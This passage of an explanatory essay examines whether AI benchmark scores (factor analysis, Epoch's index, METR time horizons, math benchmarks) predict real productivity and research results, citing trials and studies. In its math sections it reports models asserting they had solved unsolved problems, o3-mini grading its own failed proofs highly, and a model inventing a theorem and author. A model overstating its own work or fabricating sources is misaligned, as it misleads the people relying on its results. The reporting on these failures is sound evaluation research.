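The last column gives each model a single number, called the factor. Each test has an average (50, 45 and 60) and a slope (10, 15 and 5), which is how many points the score rises when the factor goes up by one. Model R has a factor of 1, so its predicted mathematics score is 45 + 15 × 1 = 60, and its actual score is 63. These predictions account for 98 percent of the variation around the three averages. In a real study nobody knows the factor beforehand, so a computer searches for the numbers that make the errors smallest.

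Someone who has run only the coding test can also use the factor to make a reasonable guess at the mathematics score. If a new model scores 66 in coding, its factor is (66 − 50)/10 = 1.6, and its expected mathematics score is 45 + 15 × 1.6 = 69.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied this approach to around 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Three factors explained about 97 percent of the variation in scores on standard benchmarks, and the first alone explained most of it. They could also forecast how stronger models would do on harder tasks from the factors of weaker ones. The two factors that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found in 2026 show that the pattern also holds on a much newer and harder set of tests.

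The Epoch Capabilities Index does something similar with a single factor. It combines results from 41 benchmarks using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which can compare models that were never run on the same test. Suppose model P scores 60 percent and model Q 90 percent on an old test, while Q scores 20 percent and model R 50 percent on a new one. Q's two results show how much harder the new test is, so the method can place R on the same scale as P. This comparison is useful once the old test is saturated.

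Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top index score of 169 in October 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had 166. The units have no meaning outside the scale. The index also has separate versions for mathematics and software, which can rank models differently from the overall score. Lee's earlier calculation, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167, so a software team choosing between them by the overall index would have picked the model with the lower software score.

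### What the correlation can't show

A shared ability is only one possible cause of scores that rise together. Older children have bigger feet and also read better, because both change with age. Model size could similarly affect both scores. A larger model trained on more data improves at almost everything, even if its skill at algebra doesn't help it write Python. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models, the main factor rose steadily with the amount of computing used in training. This finding fits the size explanation as well as it fits a general ability.

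Developers' aims are another possible cause. Leading companies train heavily on both coding and mathematics, partly because a computer can check the answers. A company with the money to do one well can usually do the other well too, so its models will score highly on both kinds of test.

People don't fit the pattern found among models. Most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have done the reverse. So whatever the common factor among models is, it isn't simply what makes people good at tests.

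The reason mathematics and coding scores rise together may not matter for prediction. The data team can use a mathematics score to estimate coding ability as long as developers keep improving both. The estimate fails when developers improve only one, for instance by training a small model for months on contest problems. To find out whether one skill supports the other, researchers have to change the training for one and measure the effect on the other.

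*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared more than 20 open models that had received extra training in reasoning, using tests of mathematics, science, coding, planning and instruction following. Most of the models that had improved in mathematics showed little of that gain in the other areas.

The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Some copies learned by imitating worked solutions, and others by reinforcement learning. Both methods raised the mathematics scores. Reinforcement learning also tended to improve the model's performance in other fields, while imitation often made it worse at things it could already do. Imitation also changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

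A rise in a mathematics score can come with better, unchanged or worse performance elsewhere, and which of these happens seems to depend largely on the training method. The controlled experiment used only one starting model, so the difference between methods may be less clear in others. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that small models which score highly on MATH after learning to copy a larger model's solutions have gained its other skills.

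### METR's time horizon

METR converts success rates into a length of time, which is easier to relate to a working day than a percentage or an index value. Its 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

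METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are fitted constants. The chance is 50 percent when the right-hand side is zero. With t in minutes, a = 4 and b = 0.8, the right-hand side is zero at log₂(t) = 5, or 32 minutes. The same model would succeed on 69 percent of 16-minute tasks and 31 percent of 64-minute tasks, and its 80 percent horizon would be just under 10 minutes.

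A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown quickly, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test had too few long tasks that the model still failed. METR, where Cotra works, later labeled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

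On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon, the length of task models can finish, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

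Some critics doubt that METR's time horizons measure what they seem to. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that an earlier version of the task set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the models of the time, many of them hacking exercises and machine-learning jobs of a kind that developers train for. One or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. METR later enlarged the set but acknowledged in January that it still contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do (METR, 2026).

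Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. For 29 percent of the tasks, an expert set the human time because METR had no usable measurements. Longer tasks were generally harder for models, but difficulty hardly changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding means equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal gains in ability.

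### Untidy tasks

METR's standard tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, so a newcomer can do them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of a program checking it. The supermarket analyst's job is messy because she has to ask what the client means and decide which caveats belong in the answer.

The November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the best a year earlier had been "clearly below the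 bar".

Epoch AI saw a similar divide when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst on open-ended ones such as designing an informative experiment. The index doesn't help much in judging the size of this divide, because most of its parts are tests with clear answers. The index also includes METR's time horizons, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

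OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks set by its own employees than on METR's original ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to quantify the difference by estimating METR horizons from Epoch's index and comparing them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

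Those ratios are rough because they rest on an extrapolation from one index to another, and because the companies may not have measured human time as METR does. METR times people who are new to a project, and employees who know the code would often do the same job faster.

A large ratio would also matter less if it stayed the same. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so internal work would lag the tidy tasks by roughly 18 months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and the horizon on METR's chart will become a less and less reliable guide to how long a job an employee can hand over.

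## Whether developers get more done with higher-scoring models

The data team could finish more analyses with either model than without one, but no more with model A than with model B. People often take evidence that AI helps as evidence that a higher-scoring model helps more. The team's fourth premise, that score differences show up in outcomes, concerns only the choice between A and B. But that choice can hardly matter if AI doesn't save programmers time, and one careful early trial found that it slowed them down.

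### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study, and paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed bug fixes and features that they wanted to work on anyway, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the programmer could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

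The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Among outside experts who had read a description of the study, economists predicted a cut of 39 percent and machine learning experts predicted 38 percent.

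The 19 percent figure adjusts for task difficulty, because the programmers' forecasts suggested that the tasks randomly assigned to AI use were slightly harder. Without the adjustment, the slowdown was 34 percent.

Screen recordings showed that when the programmers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for replies and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, where they needed the least help. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

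*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result from an earlier randomised trial at Google. All 96 engineers worked on the same complex task, and those with AI took about 21 percent less time, though the confidence interval was wide. The task was assigned and the engineers used Google's own tools, so the results of both trials can hold in their own settings.

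The models in both trials are long out of date. METR's finding that developers misjudged their own speed may hold for longer, because it is about people's judgment. The data team's analysts may also be mistaken when asked whether a new model has made them faster.

### Developers who would no longer work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had also taken part in the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

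METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out tasks that developers don't want to do without AI can hide a large benefit. Suppose that AI halves the time on five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If she submits only the second five, because she wouldn't mind doing those by hand, the trial finds no effect. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept limits on using AI. And some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while they waited, so it was hard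 to tell how long any one task had taken.

METR believes, based mainly on conversations with developers, that they gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. This is weak evidence, because METR's own trial showed that such impressions can be far off, but developers' refusals to work without AI add some support. People seldom turn down paid work on their own projects to keep a tool that does nothing for them, even if part of what they value is that the work is less tiring.

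### Microsoft's rollout

Observational studies at companies can cover far more developers than trials can, but the researchers don't assign who uses the tool. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) is one such study, conducted at Microsoft. In early 2026, engineers there could use two agents that take typed instructions in a text window, Anthropic's Claude Code and Copilot CLI, which is made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. They already had Copilot in their code editors, so the study measures what the agents added to older AI tools.

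The researchers compared engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January with a sample who never used them. They used 15 months of earlier records to estimate how the two groups' output had moved together, then used the non-users' output after 5 January to predict how many pull requests the users would have merged without the agents. The users merged 24.0 percent more than predicted over nearly four months (interval 14.5 to 33.7 percent). The gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

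The engineers had chosen to use the agents, and people who try a new tool in its first week may differ from their colleagues. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation with a false starting date in October 2025 and found almost no gap (−1.1 percent). The method therefore doesn't seem to show gains where there are none, but its estimate would still be too high if the early adopters happened to start busier projects in January.

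The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15 percent more in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks without it, and 50 percent more in weeks with five or more days. This comparison controls for differences between engineers, but not for how much they programmed each week. An engineer who spends three days on leave or in meetings will use the agent less and merge less, so some of the 50 percent increase probably reflects more programming in those weeks.

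Among engineers who used only one of the agents, merges rose by 24.9 percent in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11.4 percent in weeks with Claude Code, although Claude Code generally did better in public comparisons at the time. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers used the two for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI suited Microsoft's way of working. They disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The study doesn't compare the models behind the agents, but a harness that fits a company's systems could plausibly matter as much to its engineers as several points on a benchmark.

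### More code, but not much more software

Becker and colleagues avoided counting pull requests because AI may lead a programmer to split the same work into more pieces. Even when the extra pull requests are real work, they may not lead to a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

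Developers who used only autocomplete, which suggests code as they type, made about 40 percent more commits (recorded changes to the code). The increase was 140 percent when they also used agents that work alongside the developer, and 180 percent with agents that work unattended. But the number of releases, the versions that developers package for users, rose by only 30 percent. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps did not.

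Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding when a version is ready. A faster agent produces more code for them to review. In the supermarket analysis, a faster agent wouldn't shorten the wait for the client to explain what "more often" means.

The gains grew from one generation of tools to the next, and Demirer and colleagues found that they tracked the timing of major model launches. This is some evidence that better models help more, but it isn't conclusive, because the tools changed along with the models. For example, a developer who moves from autocomplete to an agent gets both a stronger model and a quite different way of working.

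### Benchmark scores and programmers' speed in 2024

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was the most direct early attempt to compare models' benchmark scores with how much people got done using them. Its 243 participants, about 80 percent of them students, had 35 minutes to finish as many short programming tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the others used one of seven models, either as autocomplete or in a chat window. The models received the task descriptions only if participants typed them in.

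People without AI needed an average of 400 seconds per task. Those with the weakest models, the two small versions of Code Llama, took 10 seconds longer, while those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less. Higher-scoring models did tend to go with faster work, but the sizes of the gains didn't match:

| Comparison of chat models | Difference in HumanEval score | Difference in speed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
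| Larger Code Llama against smaller | 19% higher | 22.8% faster (2.8% to 38.7% faster) |
| GPT-3.5 against larger Code Llama | 85% higher | 8.3% faster (11.2% slower to 24.6% faster) |

GPT-4o was not significantly faster to work with than GPT-3.5, and no model significantly changed the number of tasks people finished.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point, further gains on benchmarks may not bring practical gains. The data fit that idea but don't establish it, because each group had only about 25 to 39 people and the intervals in the table overlap so much that the larger difference in score could have produced the larger gain in speed.

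The results by type of task are more useful to the data team. AI cut the time for data-manipulation tasks by 26.3 percent but lengthened it by 11.4 percent for algorithm problems, which the researchers had taken from HumanEval. They had made sure that no model could solve all 17 tasks in the study, so the algorithm problems may not have been typical of HumanEval. Still, the result shows that a person working with a model may get little help on the kind of problem that the benchmark uses to score the model alone.

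### Eight percent a year

Merali (2025) reports a more encouraging trend in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as interpreting an experiment or revising a report, either without AI or with one of 13 models. People took 8 percent less time for each year later their model was released, or two minutes less on a 25-minute task.

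This figure combines the effect of using a better model with the effect of using any model at all. Merali measured progress in months since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and placed the people without AI at month zero. If every model, old or new, saved exactly 10 percent, the line would still slope down, because the people without AI would be at its start and everyone with AI would be further along.

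In a separate analysis of only the AI users, Merali found that a tenfold increase in the computing used to train their model went with about 6 percent less time, but a result that large would arise by chance about 31 percent of the time if there were no real effect. The yearly trend was weaker for tasks that involved several steps with other software, at 4.8 percent, and was not statistically significant. Participants had only a chat window, without the tools that current agents use, so the experiment reveals little about how much a newer agent would help on such tasks.

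Experts graded the answers out of 7, and for analytical and writing tasks Merali also had them grade what the models wrote on their own. The models' grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training computation, and the best averaged more than 6. But people working with a model averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. They improved on what the weaker models wrote alone but made the strongest models' work worse. A benchmark would have ranked those models correctly without predicting the quality of the work people produced with them.

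### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

None of these studies follows the same developers, on work they chose, as they switch between a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring model. Hua found a case in which many developers had to switch at the same time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later a US export control directive barred everyone from using it, and access returned on 1 July. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a gap too large to be due to chance.

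Hua studied public pull requests on GitHub. Claude Code can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped write it, so Hua could see which model each developer had used. The study's main measure is the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 89.2 percent of the pull requests that named Fable 5 and 91.7 percent of those that named Opus 4.8, the lower-scoring model. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer significant, so much of it had come from differences in which developers used each model and in which projects.

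Hua therefore used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose Fable 5 users merge 94 percent of their pull requests while they have the model and 91 percent after losing it. The 3-point fall might have another cause, such as many people being on holiday. But if the rate among developers who used Opus 4.8 all along falls from 92 to 90 percent over the same days, 2 points of the fall would probably have happened anyway. The remaining point is the estimated effect of losing Fable 5. The method assumes that without the ban, both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount, though they can start at different levels.

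The study compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. Among the Fable 5 users, the share of Claude pull requests naming Fable 5 fell from 82.3 percent to 0.9 percent during the ban. It recovered to only 26.9 percent afterwards, perhaps partly because Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use Fable 5 in the first week.

The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the data are consistent with no effect. As a check, Hua compared the ban with the two weeks before Fable 5's release, when nobody had the model either. The merge rate in those weeks was 2.6 points lower than during the ban (−6.2 to +1.1). This difference is larger than the one credited to Fable 5 and is presumably noise.

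Developers with access to Fable 5 didn't use it for everything. Hua estimates an effect of 2.7 points on the pull requests that did use it, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. Only one of the paper's many alternative calculations gave a significant result. When Hua included all the developers' pull requests, even those that didn't name a model, and weighted each developer equally, access raised the merge rate by 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1).

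### Five upgrades

Hua repeated the test on ordinary upgrades, comparing the pull requests that 1,208 developers opened in the week before a new Claude model with those they opened in the week after switching to it. These developers switched by choice rather than because of an outside event, but this part of the study covers more people.

| Upgrade in 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro score | Change in merge rate, in points (95% interval) |
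|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 53.4 to 64.3 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 64.3 to 69.2 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 69.2 to 79.2 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 79.2 to 89.9 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 63.2 to 81.3 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |
| All five combined | | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |

A sixth upgrade, from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, changed the merge rate by +1.8 points (−0.6 to +4.3). Hua left it out of the combined figure because too few of the developers who switched had contributed to other people's projects. With every upgrade in the study included, the combined figure would have been −0.4 (−1.4 to +0.6).

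Between April and September, the Opus models' score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 53.4 to 89.9 percent, but the merge rate did not clearly rise. The newer models' code also failed automatic checks about as often as before (a change of +0.3 points, with a range of −1.4 to +2.0).

### What the merge rate can and can't detect

The merge rate could have risen by only about five percentage points. In the week before an upgrade, developers who were about to switch already merged about 95 percent of their pull requests, and 84 percent of these developers merged every one. Some pull requests also go unmerged for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a change of plan.

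This ceiling doesn't fully explain the result, because Hua also looked at outcomes that had more room to improve. Developers merged about three-quarters of their pull requests within an hour, and that share didn't change when they had Fable 5, although the interval ran from −5.8 to +5.8 points. The number of pull requests merged per week has no upper limit, and developers who switched to a new model merged 2.4 percent more than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9 to +10.2 percent.

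That last interval rules out a large jump in output after a typical upgrade, but not a gain of 10 percent. An extra 10 percent from a single upgrade would be a very good gain, given that Microsoft's engineers merged 24 percent more after adopting agents. The paper's title, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, is therefore too strong, because Hua showed only that no increase was detected.

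A merge also means less in these data than in a large shared project. Hua examined 2,019 of the pull requests in detail and found that their own authors had merged 95 percent of those that were merged. In the sample, 90 percent had no approval from anyone else, and half of the merges came less than half an hour after the pull request was opened. The maintainers in METR's study often rejected code that had passed its tests, but most of these developers had no maintainer to satisfy. The merge rate therefore measures how often developers were willing to keep the code, and it may not reflect whether a better model writes code that is easier to maintain.

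The merge rate also doesn't measure how much effort a change took. If an analyst gets a working function from Fable 5 on the first attempt and from Opus 4.8 on the fourth, she merges one pull request either way. The time she saves with Fable 5 would raise her weekly total of merged pull requests only if she spent it on more programming.

The sample is also narrow. Only about 1 percent of merged pull requests written with Claude Code name the model in their description. The study covers public projects, where most of the developers were working on their own code. During the ban, only 84 of the 253 active Fable 5 users opened a pull request that mentioned Claude. When Hua included all the pull requests these developers opened, the effect of access was +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3), but Fable 5 had written so few of them that even a large benefit would have been hard to detect.

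### Whether the benchmark is to blame

Some explanations for Hua's result involve limitations of the benchmark. OpenAI judged about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks to be broken, so part of a model's gain there may not reflect better code. The benchmark also leaves out much of an engineer's work. Fable 5's supposed lead varies by test, from 10.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro to 6.4 on SWE-bench Verified and 1.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Hua attributes the small lead on Terminal-Bench largely to safety refusals, because Opus 4.8 took over one in five runs after Fable 5 refused.

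Hua's preferred explanation is that developers may give agents only the jobs they already trust them with, which the older model could also do. The benchmark need not be flawed for this to happen. Suppose the data team's requests are all easy enough for both model A and model B, and A's 20-point lead comes entirely from items harder than any the team sends. A would be more capable, as its score indicates, but the team would finish no more analyses with it.

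Two pieces of evidence support this. Hua cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, who mostly gave Claude work that was low-stakes and easy to check. And by three crude measures of difficulty, developers who switched models didn't seem to give the new one bigger jobs. Compared with those of developers who stayed with another model, their descriptions were about as long as before, mentioned about as many files, and proposed new features about as often.

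The study's short time frame makes this explanation even more likely. Fable 5's first users had it for three days before the ban, and the upgrade comparison ends one week after each release. People need longer than that to learn what they can trust a new model with. If they start giving it harder work after two or three months, the study would miss the benefit. Hua also mentions an earlier study in which contributions to open-source Python packages rose after GitHub Copilot received a better model in June 2022. At that time, the tools still failed at many everyday tasks, and developers had more to gain from an upgrade.

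The bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues describe would produce the same result even if the benchmark had no faults. So would editing like that of Merali's participants, who turned excellent drafts into average ones.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to control which work the models get. A large company could randomly assign one of two models to each task, without telling developers which one, and ask them to include jobs they would normally do without a model. If the higher-scoring model did better only on those jobs, the benchmark would be measuring a real ability that developers weren't using. If it did no better even on those jobs, the benchmark would not be tracking ability at real work.

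The data team is too small to learn much from merge rates, because Hua estimates that detecting a 3-point change after a single upgrade takes 650 to 1,500 developers. When the team tries both models on a sample of its own requests, it can include some that it has considered too hard for AI, and record how long an analyst takes to make each answer usable for the client. It should time this with a clock rather than rely on analysts' estimates, since the developers in METR's study were wrong about whether AI had saved them any time.

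## Whether contest scores foretold mathematical research

In mathematics, the fourth premise is that higher-scoring models lead to more newly proved results. These are easier to recognise than progress in programming, because an open question has either been settled or it hasn't. The best models were scoring close to the maximum on MATH by September 2024, and in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems at once. Contest scores clearly rose first, but it is less clear whether mathematicians could have used them to predict the later results, because models with near-perfect contest scores continued to fail at other kinds of mathematics.

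Contest questions graded only on the final answer demand the least. A full proof of a contest problem has to be right at every step. Proving a lemma from a research paper (a small result that helps to prove a larger one) also requires specialised knowledge, but the lemma already has a known proof, unlike an open problem, which nobody has settled.

### Right answers without proofs

American students who do well on the AIME, where every answer is a number, can qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems and requires full proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 USAMO problems to 11 reasoning models, four times each. Four judges with olympiad experience marked each proof out of 7, with two judges for each problem.

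The best model on the USAMO, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the 11 models averaged 2.0 or less. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 8.0 points, or 19 percent, although it scored 99.5 percent on the 2025 AIME with a Python interpreter, according to *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026). The need for proofs explains only part of this gap, because the USAMO is also a harder contest and the models had no Python there.

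Problem 5 shows what an answer-based grader would have missed. It asks for every positive integer k that makes

(1/(n+1)) × (C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k)

a whole number for every positive integer n. For n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2^k)/3, which is a whole number only when k is even. That rules out the odd numbers in one line, and a few more trials suggest that all even numbers work. "All even numbers" is the right answer, but most of the difficulty lies in proving that they work for every n. None of the models averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

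One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that the even numbers satisfy the condition, then boxed only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer. They also found that models often checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern continued.

Almost all of the models' answers included a claim to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't. A mathematician therefore could not have relied on these models without checking every proof. Having a model do the checking didn't solve this. When o3-mini marked its own proofs, given the marking scheme and a correct solution, it awarded them an average of 19.5 points, while the human judges had given them 0.9.

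These results were soon out of date. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which the contest's coordinators certified as a gold-medal performance. Garre and colleagues also report that AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam contest for university students, eight of them by the end of the contest. The system wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

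A specialised Google system had reached silver-medal standard at the IMO in 2024, before the general-purpose models did badly on the USAMO. AI could therefore already produce proofs, and the poor USAMO scores showed only that models trained largely on final answers hadn't learned to write them.

### Research questions with known answers

Garre and colleagues at the data company Surge AI published Riemann-Bench in April 2026. It has 25 private problems from their contributors' own research, many of which had taken the contributors weeks to solve. Each problem has a single answer that a program can check, and was accepted only after two other experts had solved it from scratch. The team ran seven models 100 times on each problem, with access to code and web search.

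The scores ranged from 2 percent for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These models or close relatives had near-perfect AIME scores. On one problem about classifying algebraic objects, a model invented a theorem and an author for it, then used the theorem to calculate a wrong answer. Garre and colleagues concluded that research-level mathematics "remains beyond current model capabilities".

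That claim was already too broad, because mathematicians had by then used language models to help solve several open problems. The benchmark also tested only 25 very hard questions. An average model in its table could answer about one of them, which gives little idea of how it would do on the many easier questions that come up in research.

At about the same time, 49 mathematicians at the workshop described in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* wrote a larger set of 100 questions based on published research. Each question had a definite answer that was hard to guess. The mathematicians could submit a question only if at most three of five leading models had answered it correctly.

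In May 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 44 questions correctly in a single attempt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 15. In September, GPT-6 Astra answered 91. Every question but one has now been answered correctly by at least one model, and the organisers think exercises based on public research have reached their limit as a test of the best models.

Part of the rise from 44 to 91 came from tools rather than better models, because the September models could search the web and run code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with a code interpreter but only 68 without one, because it spent its budget on repeated web searches. By early June, before any of the September models came out, a version of GPT-5.5 that thinks for longer and has both tools was right in 79 percent of its attempts. Much of the apparent progress over the summer was therefore already available in the spring to anyone who paid for more computing.

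Scores on FrontierMath have also climbed fast. Models solved under 2 percent of its problems when it appeared in 2024. Garre and colleagues report that a Google system called AI co-mathematician has since reached 48 percent on Tier 4, the hardest level. Scores from before June 2026 need some care, because Epoch AI published corrections to the problems that month.

### Proofs from research papers

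Mathematicians spend much of their time proving statements, a skill these benchmarks don't test. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) tests it with lemmas from papers that are days or weeks old. A language model finds each lemma and adds the definitions it needs from the rest of the paper. Other models try to prove it, and a model judges the proofs.

| Papers from | Lemmas | Best model | Proofs accepted |
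|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | about 240 | GPT-5 | 12.3% |
| February 2026 | 358 | GPT-5 | 29.6% |
| April 2026 | 120 | GPT-5.5 | 40.8% |

GPT-5 produced both of the first two results, so a better model can't explain the rise between them unless OpenAI updated GPT-5 in the meantime. The team had also changed how it selected lemmas, and one week's papers may be easier than another's.

The choice of judge matters even more. In the April batch, GPT-5.5 accepted 40.8 percent of its own proofs, while Gemini 3.1 accepted 65.8 percent of them. Peyronnet and colleagues sensibly report the stricter figure. Mathematicians reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs from the first batch and agreed with 67 to 83 percent of them, depending on the model. They have not yet reviewed the later batches.

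*TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland et al., 2026) uses theorems from theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do efficiently. The model gets the relevant definitions and earlier lemmas from a published paper and must supply a missing proof. GPT-5.6 Pro succeeded on 68 percent of the tasks. The judge was again a language model, and it had agreed with human experts on more than 90 percent of a set of test proofs. Many of the papers are old enough that the models could have trained on them, a risk that is lower with LemmaBench.

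Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show how hard it is to tell from such percentages how far a model is from doing real research. It took all four of the tests below, including the one in *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026), which draws on olympiad problems from 47 countries.

| Test | What the model has to produce | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MathNet | Solutions to olympiad problems | 78.4% |
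| TCS-Bench | Proofs of results in published papers | 30.3% |
| Leipzig, May 2026 | Final answers to research-style questions | 15% |
| Riemann-Bench | Final answers to problems from research | 6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored twice as high on TCS-Bench, which asks for proofs, as on the Leipzig questions, which ask for final answers, even though proofs are supposed to be harder. TCS-Bench supplies useful lemmas, while the Leipzig workshop rejected questions that most models could answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the five models used for that filter, which lowered its score further. A low score on a "research-level" test may mean that research is hard for the model, or that the test's builders kept only questions that were hard for it.

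### Contest skill in people

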